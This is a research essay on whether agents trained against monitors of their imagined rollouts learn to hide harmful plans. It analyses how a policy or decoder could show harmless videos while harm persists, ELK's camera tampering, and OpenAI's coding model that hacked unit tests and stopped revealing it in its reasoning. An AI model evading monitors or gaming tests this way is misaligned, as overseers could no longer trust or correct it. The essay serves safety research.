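# Training AI agents against monitors of their imagined futures: would they learn to hide their plans?

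## How world-model agents imagine, and what it means to monitor that

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given the present state and an action. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use world models to predict the results of actions before taking them. Some world models predict images, and others predict quantities that another network can turn into images, so a person or another model can look at the future the agent expects. A simple safety check is to inspect that predicted future and stop the agent if it is bad. But if engineers train an agent by rewarding predicted futures that pass inspection, the agent may learn to plan better, or it may learn to produce predictions that pass while it behaves as before.

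Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a kettle from behind a cup of water and plans to push the cup aside. Before the arm moves, its world model predicts what the push would do over the next few seconds, and a second network turns the prediction into a short video. The video might show the cup sliding a little and staying upright, or tipping over the edge of the table. A monitor is a person or model that inspects a trace (text, video or internal states) for signs of bad behaviour. Here, the monitor watches the video and approves or rejects the push.

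*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to this, tested on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup in a way that suited an instruction. If the instruction was to serve the water to a guest, for example, the gripper could not go inside the cup. A policy (the network that maps observations to actions) proposed 100 plans, and software merged them into six. A world model predicted what would happen over about four seconds under each plan. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then described each predicted outcome in words and picked the plan that best fitted the instruction. The arm succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 30% when the policy acted alone.

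### From camera image to action

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a probability distribution,

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and an action. The world model only predicts. Choosing the action is the agent's part, a division that Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, draw explicitly, since the term has drifted: researchers in reinforcement learning usually mean learned dynamics of this kind, while researchers in computer vision often mean a generator of video or 3D scenes.

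DreamerV3 is the clearest worked example of the loop. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested this agent on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The description of the loop below does not assume a particular way of choosing actions.

1. A camera image $x_t$ arrives.
2. An encoder compresses it into a short code $z_t$. A running memory $h_t$ carries what earlier images and actions contributed, such as how fast the cup was already moving. Together $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state, the vector of numbers in which the model encodes the situation and on which it computes.
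3. The model takes a candidate action $a_t$, updates its memory, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t)$, and predicts the next code from the memory alone. No new camera image enters, so it can repeat this step as often as the designers like. The result is an imagined rollout, a sequence of future states that the world model predicts for a sequence of actions.
4. A reward predictor scores each imagined state. The agent adds up the scores, counting later ones slightly less (DreamerV3 multiplies by 0.997 per step). DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps, and a further network, the critic, estimates what would come after them.
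5. The agent chooses an action.
6. If anyone wants to look, a decoder turns the latent states into images. The output is a rendered rollout.

Agents carry out the fifth step in two ways. Some search, comparing many imagined rollouts when they make a decision. Others train an actor, a network that learns from past imagined rollouts which action tends to work well and then outputs one directly. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, count 45,000 latent predictions per plan for a standard search method, against 20 for the learned controller they propose. Both methods compare predicted latent states with the latent state of a goal image, so neither needs to generate an image of the future. No monitor could follow the 45,000 predictions one by one, so at most it would see the chosen plan and perhaps a few alternatives.

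Decoding also loses information. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, treats any video as a partial and lossy view of the world behind it, in which different states of the world can look identical. A cup of water and a cup of bleach, for example, may look the same on video. The survey also distinguishes temporal coherence, which means that neighbouring frames fit together, from world consistency, which means that some possible course of events could have produced the clip. Neither implies the other, so a smooth clip can show a future that could not happen.

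The cup experiment gives some idea of how much accuracy a judge loses by relying on rendered pictures. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, described the outcome of the grasp correctly 36% of the time from the decoded predictions and 61% of the time from real camera images of what followed. The system that Wu and colleagues favoured read the latent states directly and reached 87%. Comparing that figure with GPT-4o's overstates the advantage of latent states, because the researchers had fine-tuned the latent reader for this task and had not fine-tuned GPT-4o. The drop from 61% to 36% is cleaner evidence, since only the images changed, though it combines errors of prediction with errors of decoding.

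### Where the images sit

How much a rendered rollout can reveal depends on its place in the agent's design.

When a Dreamer agent is trained, its decoder reconstructs the camera image from the latent state, and the reconstruction errors train the encoder to retain visual information. The actor learns only from latent rollouts, without decoded images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second Dreamer version, gives a practical reason for leaving the images out: a single graphics processor can then simulate 2,500 latent trajectories in parallel. Once trained, DreamerV3's actor picks actions from the present latent state without simulating the future. If engineers made a video of the agent's next few seconds for an inspector, the agent would not use it to choose its actions. Much the same holds for Dreamer 4, whose imagined Minecraft sequences Hafner,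 Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, decode "for visualization". The parts of Dreamer 4's network that predict frames do not receive the task as input, so the task can affect a predicted future only through the actions it leads to.

Other agents plan in latent space and have no decoder. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a controller for continuous movement that learns to predict rewards and later latent states "without decoding observations". *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, whose hidden state likewise does not have to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. Getting pictures from such an agent after training requires fitting a decoder to it. That decoder can recover only what the latent state kept, and would presumably fill in the rest with whatever was typical of its training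 images.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained a decoder together with the agent, which then played board games slightly better than an agent without one and had mixed results on Atari. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted the latent states directly, without producing pictures of the future, and found that states close to each other in the game's dynamics were close together on the plot. A researcher can learn something about the model from such a plot, but a monitor couldn't use it to check whether the cup is about to fall.

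A world model that outputs images can also serve as a simulator for a separate policy. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) lists planning, policy evaluation and the production of synthetic training data among the uses. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the policy outputs a short run of actions, and the world model predicts the camera images that would follow. The last predicted image goes back to the policy as though the camera had just taken it, and the cycle repeats until the rollout is long enough to judge. The policy therefore depends on predicted images inside the simulator, but uses real camera images when the robot moves for real.

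World action models merge the two jobs. A world action model is a robot policy that learns to generate future video together with actions, which *EVO-WAM* (2026) writes as

$$(\hat V_k, \hat A_k) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k, \ell),$$

where $h_k$ holds the recent images and the robot's own position, $\ell$ is the instruction, and one set of parameters $\theta$ yields both the video $\hat V_k$ and the actions $\hat A_k$. Not every system under this name works so symmetrically. Zhang and colleagues also include policies that first generate a video of the wanted future and then have another network work out the actions that would realise it. Some policies stop short of a full video and pass the video network's internal features to the action network, a saving in computation that makes the plan harder to inspect. Others predict video only as a training exercise and drop that branch when the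 robot acts. Fast-WAM belongs to this last group, according to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), whereas DreamZero and LingBot-VA keep predicting video while they act. *Enfold* (2026) draws from several such systems the conclusion that useful context from a world model "need not take the form of decoded video".

Even when a system generates a video, the order of generation matters. *OpenWAM* (2026) distinguishes four orders, and the last column of the table below follows from how each order connects the two streams.

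| Order | How video and actions arise | Can a change to the video alter the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Both take shape together, each reading the other's unfinished prediction | Yes |
| Video to action | The video comes first, and the model derives the actions from it | Yes |
| Action to video | The actions come first, and the model then predicts the video | No, the actions are already complete |
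| Decoupled | Both arise at once, and neither reads the other | No |

A trace is load-bearing if the system needs it, so that changing the trace changes the action. A "yes" in the table means only that a path from video to action exists. To find out whether a trained network relies on that path, researchers have to change the video and see what the robot does.

### Watching, filtering and training

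If a monitor only watches, it records that the cup will fall and perhaps alerts someone, but it doesn't change the arm's plan or parameters.

A monitor that filters stands between plan and execution. Wu and colleagues' cup robot works this way. In their notation the robot executes

$$\mathbf{a}^{\star} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a} \in \{\mathbf{a}^1,\dots,\mathbf{a}^K\}} \mathbb{E}\left[R(\mathbf{o};\ell)\right],$$

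the plan, out of $K$ proposals, whose predicted observations $\mathbf{o}$ best satisfy the instruction $\ell$. The policy learns nothing from this and would propose the same six plans tomorrow. Filtering is still a form of selection, though. If the world model wrongly predicts that one of the pushes is safe, the filter will favour that push, and the more plans it can choose from, the likelier such an error is to be among them. Bansal and colleagues warn of the same problem when a controller optimises its actions through a learned model, and they penalise actions unlike those in the recorded data to contain it. The general name is model exploitation: a policy's use of a world model's errors to obtain imagined success that does not occur in reality. With a pure filter, at least, the pressure starts afresh at each decision.

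Some systems are close to the boundary between filtering and training. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the monitor can answer "none of the above". A calibration procedure turns the monitor's probabilities into a set of answers that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate. If several plans remain, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over, and that person's corrections then train an addition to the policy. The monitor's verdict determines when the robot learns, but the robot learns from the person's movements and isn't rewarded for producing videos that pass the monitor.

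Training against a monitor means using the monitor's verdict as part of the reward or loss, so that the inspected system adapts to it. For the cup, let $m$ be 1 when the monitor rejects the rendered rollout $\hat x_{1:H}$ and 0 when it approves. The agent would then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k} r_{k} - \lambda\, m(\hat x_{1:H})\right],$$

its ordinary discounted reward minus a penalty, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily a rejection weighs. Of the three uses, only this one changes the agent's parameters. Robotics is already moving in this direction: *EVO-WAM* has a world action model learn from rollouts that it generated itself, after a verification step and without feedback from real execution.

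The penalty's effect depends on which parameters the training updates. In Dreamer 4's imagination training, Hafner and colleagues update only the small networks that choose actions and estimate value, and freeze the large one that predicts frames. A penalty added at that stage could make the agent choose other actions, but it could not teach the frame predictor to make the same actions look safer. They report small further gains from training the large network too, but this requires keeping the prediction losses to preserve its ability to predict frames. In a world action model with shared parameters, the same penalty might change the actions, the video, or the relation between them.

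### The hypothesis in three parts

The worry comes from language models, which often write a chain of thought, the text of their reasoning before an answer or action, and which in some experiments kept misbehaving after training had penalised the incriminating text. Applied to imagery, the hypothesis is that an agent trained against a monitor of its rendered rollouts will render harmless futures, go on causing harmful ones, and make its decisions where the rendering does not reach. That is really three claims:

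- **The rendering becomes harmless-looking.** After training, the monitor rejects far fewer rendered rollouts than before.
- **The bad behaviour persists.** On the real table, cups go on falling about as often as they did.
- **The decision is computed somewhere the rendering does not show.** The latent state, or some other part of the network, carries the information that the cup will fall, and the agent acts on it even though the video shows the cup standing.

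If the videos improve and the cups stop falling, the agent has learned to plan better, which was the aim of the training. If the cups keep falling even though the videos improve, the training has produced obfuscation, a change that makes the trace look harmless to the monitor while the bad behaviour continues. Obfuscation need not be deliberate, but it lowers the agent's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict the agent's behaviour from the trace it inspects.

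Obfuscation alone does not show that the agent has a hidden plan. The arm may have learned a kind of push that its world model wrongly predicts to be safe, in which case no part of the agent represents the falling cup and there is no plan to hide. That would be model exploitation, and better training data for the world model might fix it. To distinguish model exploitation from a hidden plan, an experimenter would have to look for a representation of the falling cup in the latent states, and also edit what the agent computes to see whether the action changes.

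Finding that an agent's actions do not depend on the video also does not prove that training hid the decision from the monitor. DreamerV3's actor never used the decoded images, so editing them would leave its actions unchanged both before and after any penalty. A fair test therefore needs measurements from before and after training. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent against a monitor of its rendered rollouts and then checked all three claims, so the evidence for and against the hypothesis is indirect.

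## What theory predicts when rendered rollouts are penalised

Even without a direct experiment, we can work out from the training objective what a penalty on rendered rollouts can change. The four cases below differ in which parts of the agent the penalty updates. They are reasoned from the design of these agents, except where a named study reports a measurement.

Write $\phi$ for the parameters of the policy, $\omega$ for those of the dynamics model (the part of a world model that predicts the next latent state) and $\psi$ for those of the decoder $D$. If the monitor gives a score $M$ from 0, harmless, to 1, certainly bad, instead of a plain verdict, the penalised objective becomes

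$$J(\phi,\omega,\psi)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[M\left(D_\psi(\hat z_{1:H})\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\hat z_{1:H}$ are the latent states that the dynamics model predicts for the policy's actions. All three sets of parameters affect the monitor's score, but a real cup responds only to the arm's movements, which come from the policy. Changing the decoder can't keep a cup on the table. Changing the dynamics model can do so only indirectly, through the latent states that the policy reads.

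World models that predict images learn by minimising a prediction loss, which measures how far their predicted frames are from the frames a camera recorded. This loss usually acts alongside the penalty, and opposes it where the penalty favours a false picture, as long as the recordings include similar situations.

### Updating only the policy

If the engineers freeze the world model and the decoder, the penalty can change only which actions the arm takes. The honest solution is to push more gently or go around the cup.

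Training could also lower the monitor's score while cups keep falling. The policy might exploit the world model's errors, send the cup over an edge that the camera doesn't cover, or topple it after the rollout ends (on the seventeenth step, in DreamerV3's case). It might also depart from the rendered plan. If it picks a new action at every step and can detect some difference between imagined and real states, it could push gently in the imagined ones and hard in the real ones. Learning to do this would require some training on real outcomes, because a policy trained purely in imagination gains nothing from behaving differently in reality.

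Model errors are the best documented of these. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The policy found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the model's monsters from shooting at all. Such a policy could reach the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time in the model but do worse than random play in the real game. Those rollouts would have looked harmless to a monitor, although nobody had penalised them and the policy had no plan to hide.

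*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors like this. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the true dynamics and $\mathcal{T}'$ the learned ones. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)>J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi')>J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

Such a pair of policies always exists if the set of policies allows small changes in every direction, unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem. A monitor that scored each predicted state separately would in effect be part of the reward, so the theorem would cover its penalty too. The theorem applies to finite sets of states and actions, and it doesn't show that training will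 find the misranked policies.

The same work derives a "safe horizon", the longest effective planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ at which the two models are guaranteed not to disagree about any pair of policies by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on both sides. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step it is

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

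where $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. With $\varepsilon=1$, a disagreement worth one step of full reward, this reduces to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A 1% error then allows 11 steps and a 4% error allows 6. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, and a guarantee at that length would require an error below about 0.001%. This is a worst-case bound with a strict tolerance, so a much less accurate model may still rank most policies correctly. It does mean that the accuracy of a world model over one step says little about whether a long rollout can be trusted under optimisation.

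*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) lists three methods that can reduce how much a policy gains from the world model's errors: MOPO subtracts a penalty for the model's uncertainty from the reward, MOReL penalises the policy for entering states the model does not know well, and COMBO keeps value estimates conservative without measuring uncertainty. None of them helps with a fall that happens outside the camera's frame, which requires more cameras, or after the rollout ends, which requires longer rollouts. Executing exactly the actions the monitor saw would stop the policy from departing from its plan, but the arm could not then correct itself when the cup slid further than expected.

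### Updating the dynamics model or the decoder

If the penalty also reaches the dynamics model, the honest solution is still a better push, perhaps with better predictions as well. But training can now also lower the score by making the model predict that cups stay upright whatever the arm does. As the hypothesis of hidden plans describes, training could also leave the falling cup encoded in the latent state in a form that the policy uses but the decoder ignores.

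The prediction loss discourages both changes where the recordings include falling cups, because either change would make the decoded frames wrong. How strongly it does so depends on how common such recordings are. If one recorded push in a thousand ends in a fall, mispredicting every fall raises the loss on only one recording in a thousand, while the penalty may apply to every imagined rollout in which a cup would fall. For pushes that nobody has recorded, the prediction loss does little to discourage either change directly.

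What the dynamics model learns also depends on whether the monitor judges how good a rollout is or how realistic it is. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses preferences between pairs of imagined rollouts to correct a dynamics model directly. In its example, an agent's model of a maze lets it pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. Someone asked which rollout does the task better may choose the shortcut and so reinforce the model's error, while someone asked which is more realistic would reject it. Likewise, a monitor that prefers safe-looking videos rewards the dynamics model for predicting that the cup survives a hard push, whereas one that prefers realistic videos rewards it for predicting the fall.

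Experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues in small simulated puzzles give some support to the realistic version. In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 preference labels concentrated where the model was uncertain raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. A model trained from scratch on preferences needed about a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, even though the labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics. On another puzzle, Sokoban, spreading the labels evenly made an already trained model slightly worse. The researchers suggest that updates from inaccurate imagined transitions had overwritten correct knowledge. They had fine-tuned on preferences alone, without the original recordings, so the result is also a reason to keep training with the prediction loss.

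If the penalty can change only the decoder, the agent acts exactly as before and cups fall just as often. The penalty can make the decoder more accurate only if it was drawing safe states as dangerous ones, for instance by blurring a standing cup until it seemed to tilt. Any other drop in the monitor's score comes from drawing an upright cup when the latent state encodes a falling one. This wouldn't reduce task performance in a Dreamer agent, because its policy doesn't use the decoded images. The reconstruction loss on real frames is the main constraint on this kind of misdrawing. Engineers could check for it by training a second decoder on the same latent states, without the penalty, and looking for rollouts where the two decoders disagree.

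### Updating one network for video and action

In a world action model, the penalty trains a single network that generates both the action and the video. The network can avoid the penalty honestly, by generating a gentle push and a video of it, or it can obfuscate by generating a hard push with the same video of a gentle one.

Training on recorded episodes discourages this separation between video and actions, because each episode pairs a video with the actions that produced it, and a network that mismatches them does worse on the ordinary training loss. This pressure could weaken when a model learns from rollouts it generated itself, as in *EVO-WAM*. If the inspection of those rollouts didn't compare the actions with the video, a mismatched pair could pass and become training data.

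If the model generates the video first and derives its actions from it, the action part of the network would have to learn to ignore or reinterpret the video before the two could diverge. Designs in which the video can't affect the actions don't have this obstacle. In any of these designs, comparing the video with what the camera records after execution would reveal the mismatch, but only after the cup has fallen.

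### The cost of hiding

In all four cases, whether training favours hiding depends on how much task performance the agent loses by hiding. Suppose that going around the cup earns a task reward of 0.6 and shoving through it earns 1.0, because the arm gets to the kettle sooner. The monitor flags a visible shove with probability 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 1. Let $c$ be the task performance the agent loses by making the shove invisible to the monitor.

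| Plan | Task reward | Chance of a flag | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest path | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Visible shortcut | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hidden shortcut | $1.0-c$ | 0 | $1.0-c$ |

Hiding beats honesty when $1.0-c>0.6$, that is, when $c$ is below 0.4, provided training finds the hidden shortcut at all.

Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help once the shortcut is fully hidden, because a plan that the monitor never flags incurs no penalty. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.44, the visible shortcut is worse than the honest path, and a heavier penalty doesn't change the choice between honesty and hiding. Better detection does help. If the monitor still catches the hidden shortcut 30% of the time, hiding beats honesty only when $c$ is below 0.1. False alarms favour hiding, since a monitor that flags 10% of honest plans reduces their value to 0.5 and raises the threshold for $c$ to 0.5.

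The cost $c$ differs greatly between designs. It is about zero when the decoder can change images that the policy never uses. It may be large when a robot derives precise movements from its imagined video, since a video of the wrong push would probably lead to the wrong movement. Altering the video and observing the robot's actions therefore gives indirect evidence about $c$.

Even if hiding would earn more reward, the agent may not learn to do it, because training strengthens behaviour that the agent already tries now and then. If it often happens to push gently but almost never pairs a hard push with a gentle video, it may become honest instead. A long training run or a heavily randomised policy gives it more chances to discover the hidden shortcut.

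The honest path and the hidden shortcut both leave the monitor's score at zero, so an engineer can't tell from the score which one training has produced. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, observed this ambiguity in code-writing language models, whose scores were equally low whether they cheated rarely or almost constantly. To find out which one the arm has learned, somebody has to count the cups on the floor.

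### Filtering also selects

A filter's errors can matter when the robot has many plans to choose from. Suppose that 20 of the arm's 100 candidate plans are bad, and that the monitor catches 90% of the bad plans and rejects no good ones. Then 80 good plans and 2 bad ones pass. If the robot executes one of these at random, the filter has cut the risk of executing a bad plan from 20% to 2.4%.

Robots usually execute the plan with the highest predicted reward, however. If bad plans always score highest, the robot picks a bad one whenever at least one is available. With 50 passing plans, the chance of that is

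$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{2}{82}\right)^{50}\approx 0.71.$$

With six passing plans, the risk is about 14%. The assumption is deliberately extreme. If bad plans scored no better than good ones, the risk would stay at 2.4% for any number of plans. Real shortcuts are probably somewhere in between, since an agent has little use for one that doesn't raise its score.

The same arithmetic applies to whole agents. The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a hypothetical example in which developers' training ideas produce a misaligned system 90% of the time, and 90% of aligned systems but only 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. If the developers discard each system that fails and train a new one from a different idea, then out of 100 systems, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a passing system has a 50% chance of being aligned. Getting a passing system would take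 five or six attempts on average. If they instead add the test to the training loss, the post argues, the chance of an aligned system probably stays near 10%, on the assumption that every misaligned system that fails is similar to a misaligned one that passes. In terms of the kettle example, this assumes that hiding loses no reward and is easy for training to find.

The 50% follows from the stated assumptions, but the post acknowledges that the 10% is an intuition about what training would do. One commenter objected that training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because if alignment is hard, nearly all of them may fail. The post also concedes that validation helps little when few systems are aligned to begin with. If 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass a test, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply,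 *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the sharp division between training and validation, since ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signals of alignment. It recommends training on some of them and holding others in reserve. On either view, developers who penalise rendered rollouts would want to keep some other monitor out of the loss.

### When the two rewards conflict

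So far the example has assumed that the task reward favours the shove. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, made that kind of assumption the centre of a framework for chains of thought. They split the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final result, and a chain-of-thought reward, which depends only on the text of the reasoning. The output reward shapes the computation needed to get the result. The chain-of-thought reward shapes the words. What happens to monitorability depends on whether the same reasoning can satisfy both:

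- **In conflict.** Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that earns the output reward. An example is a penalty for mentioning cheating, combined with tests that are easiest to pass by cheating.
- **Orthogonal.** Some text scores well and also describes the computation accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters doesn't stop a model from announcing in capitals that it will cheat.
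- **Aligned.** Producing text that scores well makes the model carry out computation that improves its results, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a derivation.

The researchers tested these categories on two tasks. In one, a language model wrote code with a backdoor, a deliberately planted weakness, and the monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The researchers combined each task's output reward with different reasoning rewards and predicted the effect of every combination from its category. They then trained the models, using both full reinforcement learning and a lighter method that works through the model's context. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards but stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. Even a length limit could conflict with the coin task,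 by leading the model to use abbreviations too ambiguous for a monitor to interpret.

Conflicting rewards were also considerably harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to language models' strong tendency to reason openly, and they think it explains why some earlier attempts to provoke obfuscation failed. Zhou and Tao take the same work as evidence that conflicting rewards can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested only two tasks, too few to establish a general law, and they chose the tasks and sorted the rewards themselves. Still, the predictions they drew from their categories could have turned out wrong.

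For imagery, the framework suggests asking whether the plan with the highest task reward would pass inspection if the agent rendered it truthfully. If the arm earns more by shoving the cup, a penalty on videos of falling cups is in conflict with the task. Requiring videos to use a certain camera angle or stay in focus is orthogonal, as long as the harm is still visible from that angle. Rewarding videos that match what the camera later records is probably aligned, at least where the agent uses its predictions to plan.

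Changing the task reward can change the category even if the monitor stays the same. If the designers deduct 0.5 from the task reward for every spilled cup, the shove earns 0.5 and the honest path still earns 0.6, so the conflict is gone. But a monitor is most useful for harms that the designers did not think to deduct for, and in those cases the harmful plan is most likely to earn more task reward than the honest one. Penalising the monitor's findings therefore risks creating a conflict where the monitor is most useful.

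The framework is least informative about agents that don't need their video to act. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that reasoning starts out transparent, and they focus on computation that needs the chain of thought. A Dreamer policy doesn't need its decoded images to choose actions, so the difficulty of optimising conflicting rewards would not keep the images transparent.

### Harmless videos that are accurate

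A bad plan can also produce an accurate video that looks harmless. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

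Many action sequences would lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal. Some protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a theft. The search rates these the same, and a more powerful search can find more elaborate tricks. The prediction loss doesn't penalise them, because the camera really would show a diamond, so the prediction is correct. The arm could likewise slide a box in front of the camera before shoving the cup. The argument applies to monitors used to filter plans as well as those used to train the agent, because it assumes only a search over plans.

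To predict the tampered footage, a predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues propose training a reporter, an extra output of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, but two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. They differ only where the video would fool a person, and people can't label those cases reliably. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

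A decoder trained on a monitor's approval resembles the human simulator, because it learns to produce what a viewer will accept. Training the decoder on real frames instead removes that incentive, but its output then shows only what the camera will record.

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. AI assistants could help people understand more. Or an optimiser could search for the description of the world that best helps people predict the video, and people could adopt it. They construct a counterexample to each. In the counterexample to the third, the best description has no element that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so nobody knows how to read the answer from it. They call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the system and the person divide the world into different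 things.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe one coherent way for it to fail, however unlikely, because they want methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. For the same reason, they support installing more cameras but don't rely on them. A present-day robot arm is far less capable than the systems they have in mind, and a second camera behind the box might be enough.

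Later work at the Alignment Research Center tries to avoid the need for labels on deceptive cases. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to separate predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will merely appear to stay. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains why that might be possible. Predicted camera frames normally fit together because the room is coherent, but after tampering they do so because someone designed a convincing fiction. A detector that could recognise the unusual mechanism behind a good-looking prediction could raise an alarm without first having seen that particular trick.

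### Could world models be easier to read?

There is also a case for optimism, more about the latent states than the videos. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that an advanced AI's world model should be the easiest part of it for people to interpret, and that interpreting it perfectly would be enough to align the system. One premise is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that different learners arrive at similar concepts because of how the world is structured. If "cup" and "falling" are such concepts, an accurate world model should contain something close to them.

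The other premise is that a world model has to store its information in a consistent format that stays stable over time, because many parts of the agent read it, including the planner and the learned habits that drive routine actions. Someone who worked out the format could then read all of the information instead of decoding each concept separately. Goals and habits don't have to meet this requirement, so they might have no consistent format. If the premise holds, hidden plans would be easier to detect. A policy that acts on the knowledge that the cup will fall needs that knowledge in usable form, so a monitor that reads latent states could look for it there even if the decoder doesn't show the cup falling.

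The latent reader's success with Wu and colleagues' cup robot is consistent with this account. But that reader had learned from labelled examples of the outcomes it had to describe, and the robot's training included no penalty that would favour moving the information elsewhere.

The essay divides a world model into a store of concepts and a simulation engine that runs imagined scenarios, and says its arguments apply mainly to the store. The engine produces the imagined rollouts. The essay says that seeing which concepts are active there should give "some insight", but is less sure that everything could be read. It also acknowledges contrary evidence from language models. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers to questions about the tower matched the edit, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. The fact was evidently not stored in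 one place that every part of the model used. The essay's preferred explanations are that present systems are not yet capable enough to need a unified world model, or that researchers haven't found it.

One reader objected in the comments that a world model can divide the same reality in many ways, and that training determines which of them it represents well. Another was optimistic about objects such as chairs but pessimistic about human values. This distinction helps when monitoring robot arms, because many of the relevant harms are physical events involving ordinary objects. A more basic objection, the ontology mismatch, is that even ordinary objects might have no counterpart in the best predictive model. Parmar notes that latent states lack direct physical meaning, so an auditor needs an interpreter, and the interpreter can be wrong.

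In the same discussion, a participant responded to a proposal for a world model written in ordinary language. The participant, who had considered the idea before, expected the wording to drift towards alien concepts, and expected hidden messages if developers forced it to look readable. This is a guess about systems nobody has built. If it is right, the readability of latent states is a reason both to inspect them and to keep the results of the inspection out of the reward. Experiments that put detectors of internal states into the reward partly test this prediction.

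## Experiments and accidents in which chains of thought were graded

Most of the direct evidence about training against monitors comes from language models. Another model can easily read and score their chains of thought. Researchers have deliberately included these scores in the reward, and companies have done so by accident. The chain of thought corresponds to the rendered rollout in the kettle example, and cheating on a task corresponds to knocking over the cup.

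### The coding experiments of 2025

The analogy goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They studied a reasoning model of the same generation as OpenAI's o3-mini while it learned to program through reinforcement learning. In each task, the model earned the reward if its code passed a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether other code gives the right results.

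The model found reward hacks, which are ways to pass without solving the task. Two worked across many tasks. One ended the program with the code that signals success before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. The model often wrote such plans openly in its chain of thought, for instance a plan to make a checking function always return "true".

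Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor, which was less capable than the model it was checking. It caught 95% of instances of the two widespread hacks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so the agent scored lower when its chain of thought revealed a hack. With a small amount of this training, the agent cheated less and did better at the real task. With more training, the monitor detected almost no hacking, but the agent still hacked at a significant rate. OpenAI concluded that penalising the "bad thoughts" had not stopped most of the misbehaviour.

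The result supports the first two parts of the hypothesis, as applied to text, because the trace came to look harmless while the bad behaviour persisted. It supports the third part less directly. The agent must have computed the decision to cheat even though the text no longer showed it, but Baker and colleagues did not locate that computation inside the network.

The hacks were also easy to carry out. Ending a program early takes one line of code, so an agent that has already learned to do this loses little by not writing about it. The experiment is much weaker evidence about harmful plans that an agent can carry out only by working through them in writing.

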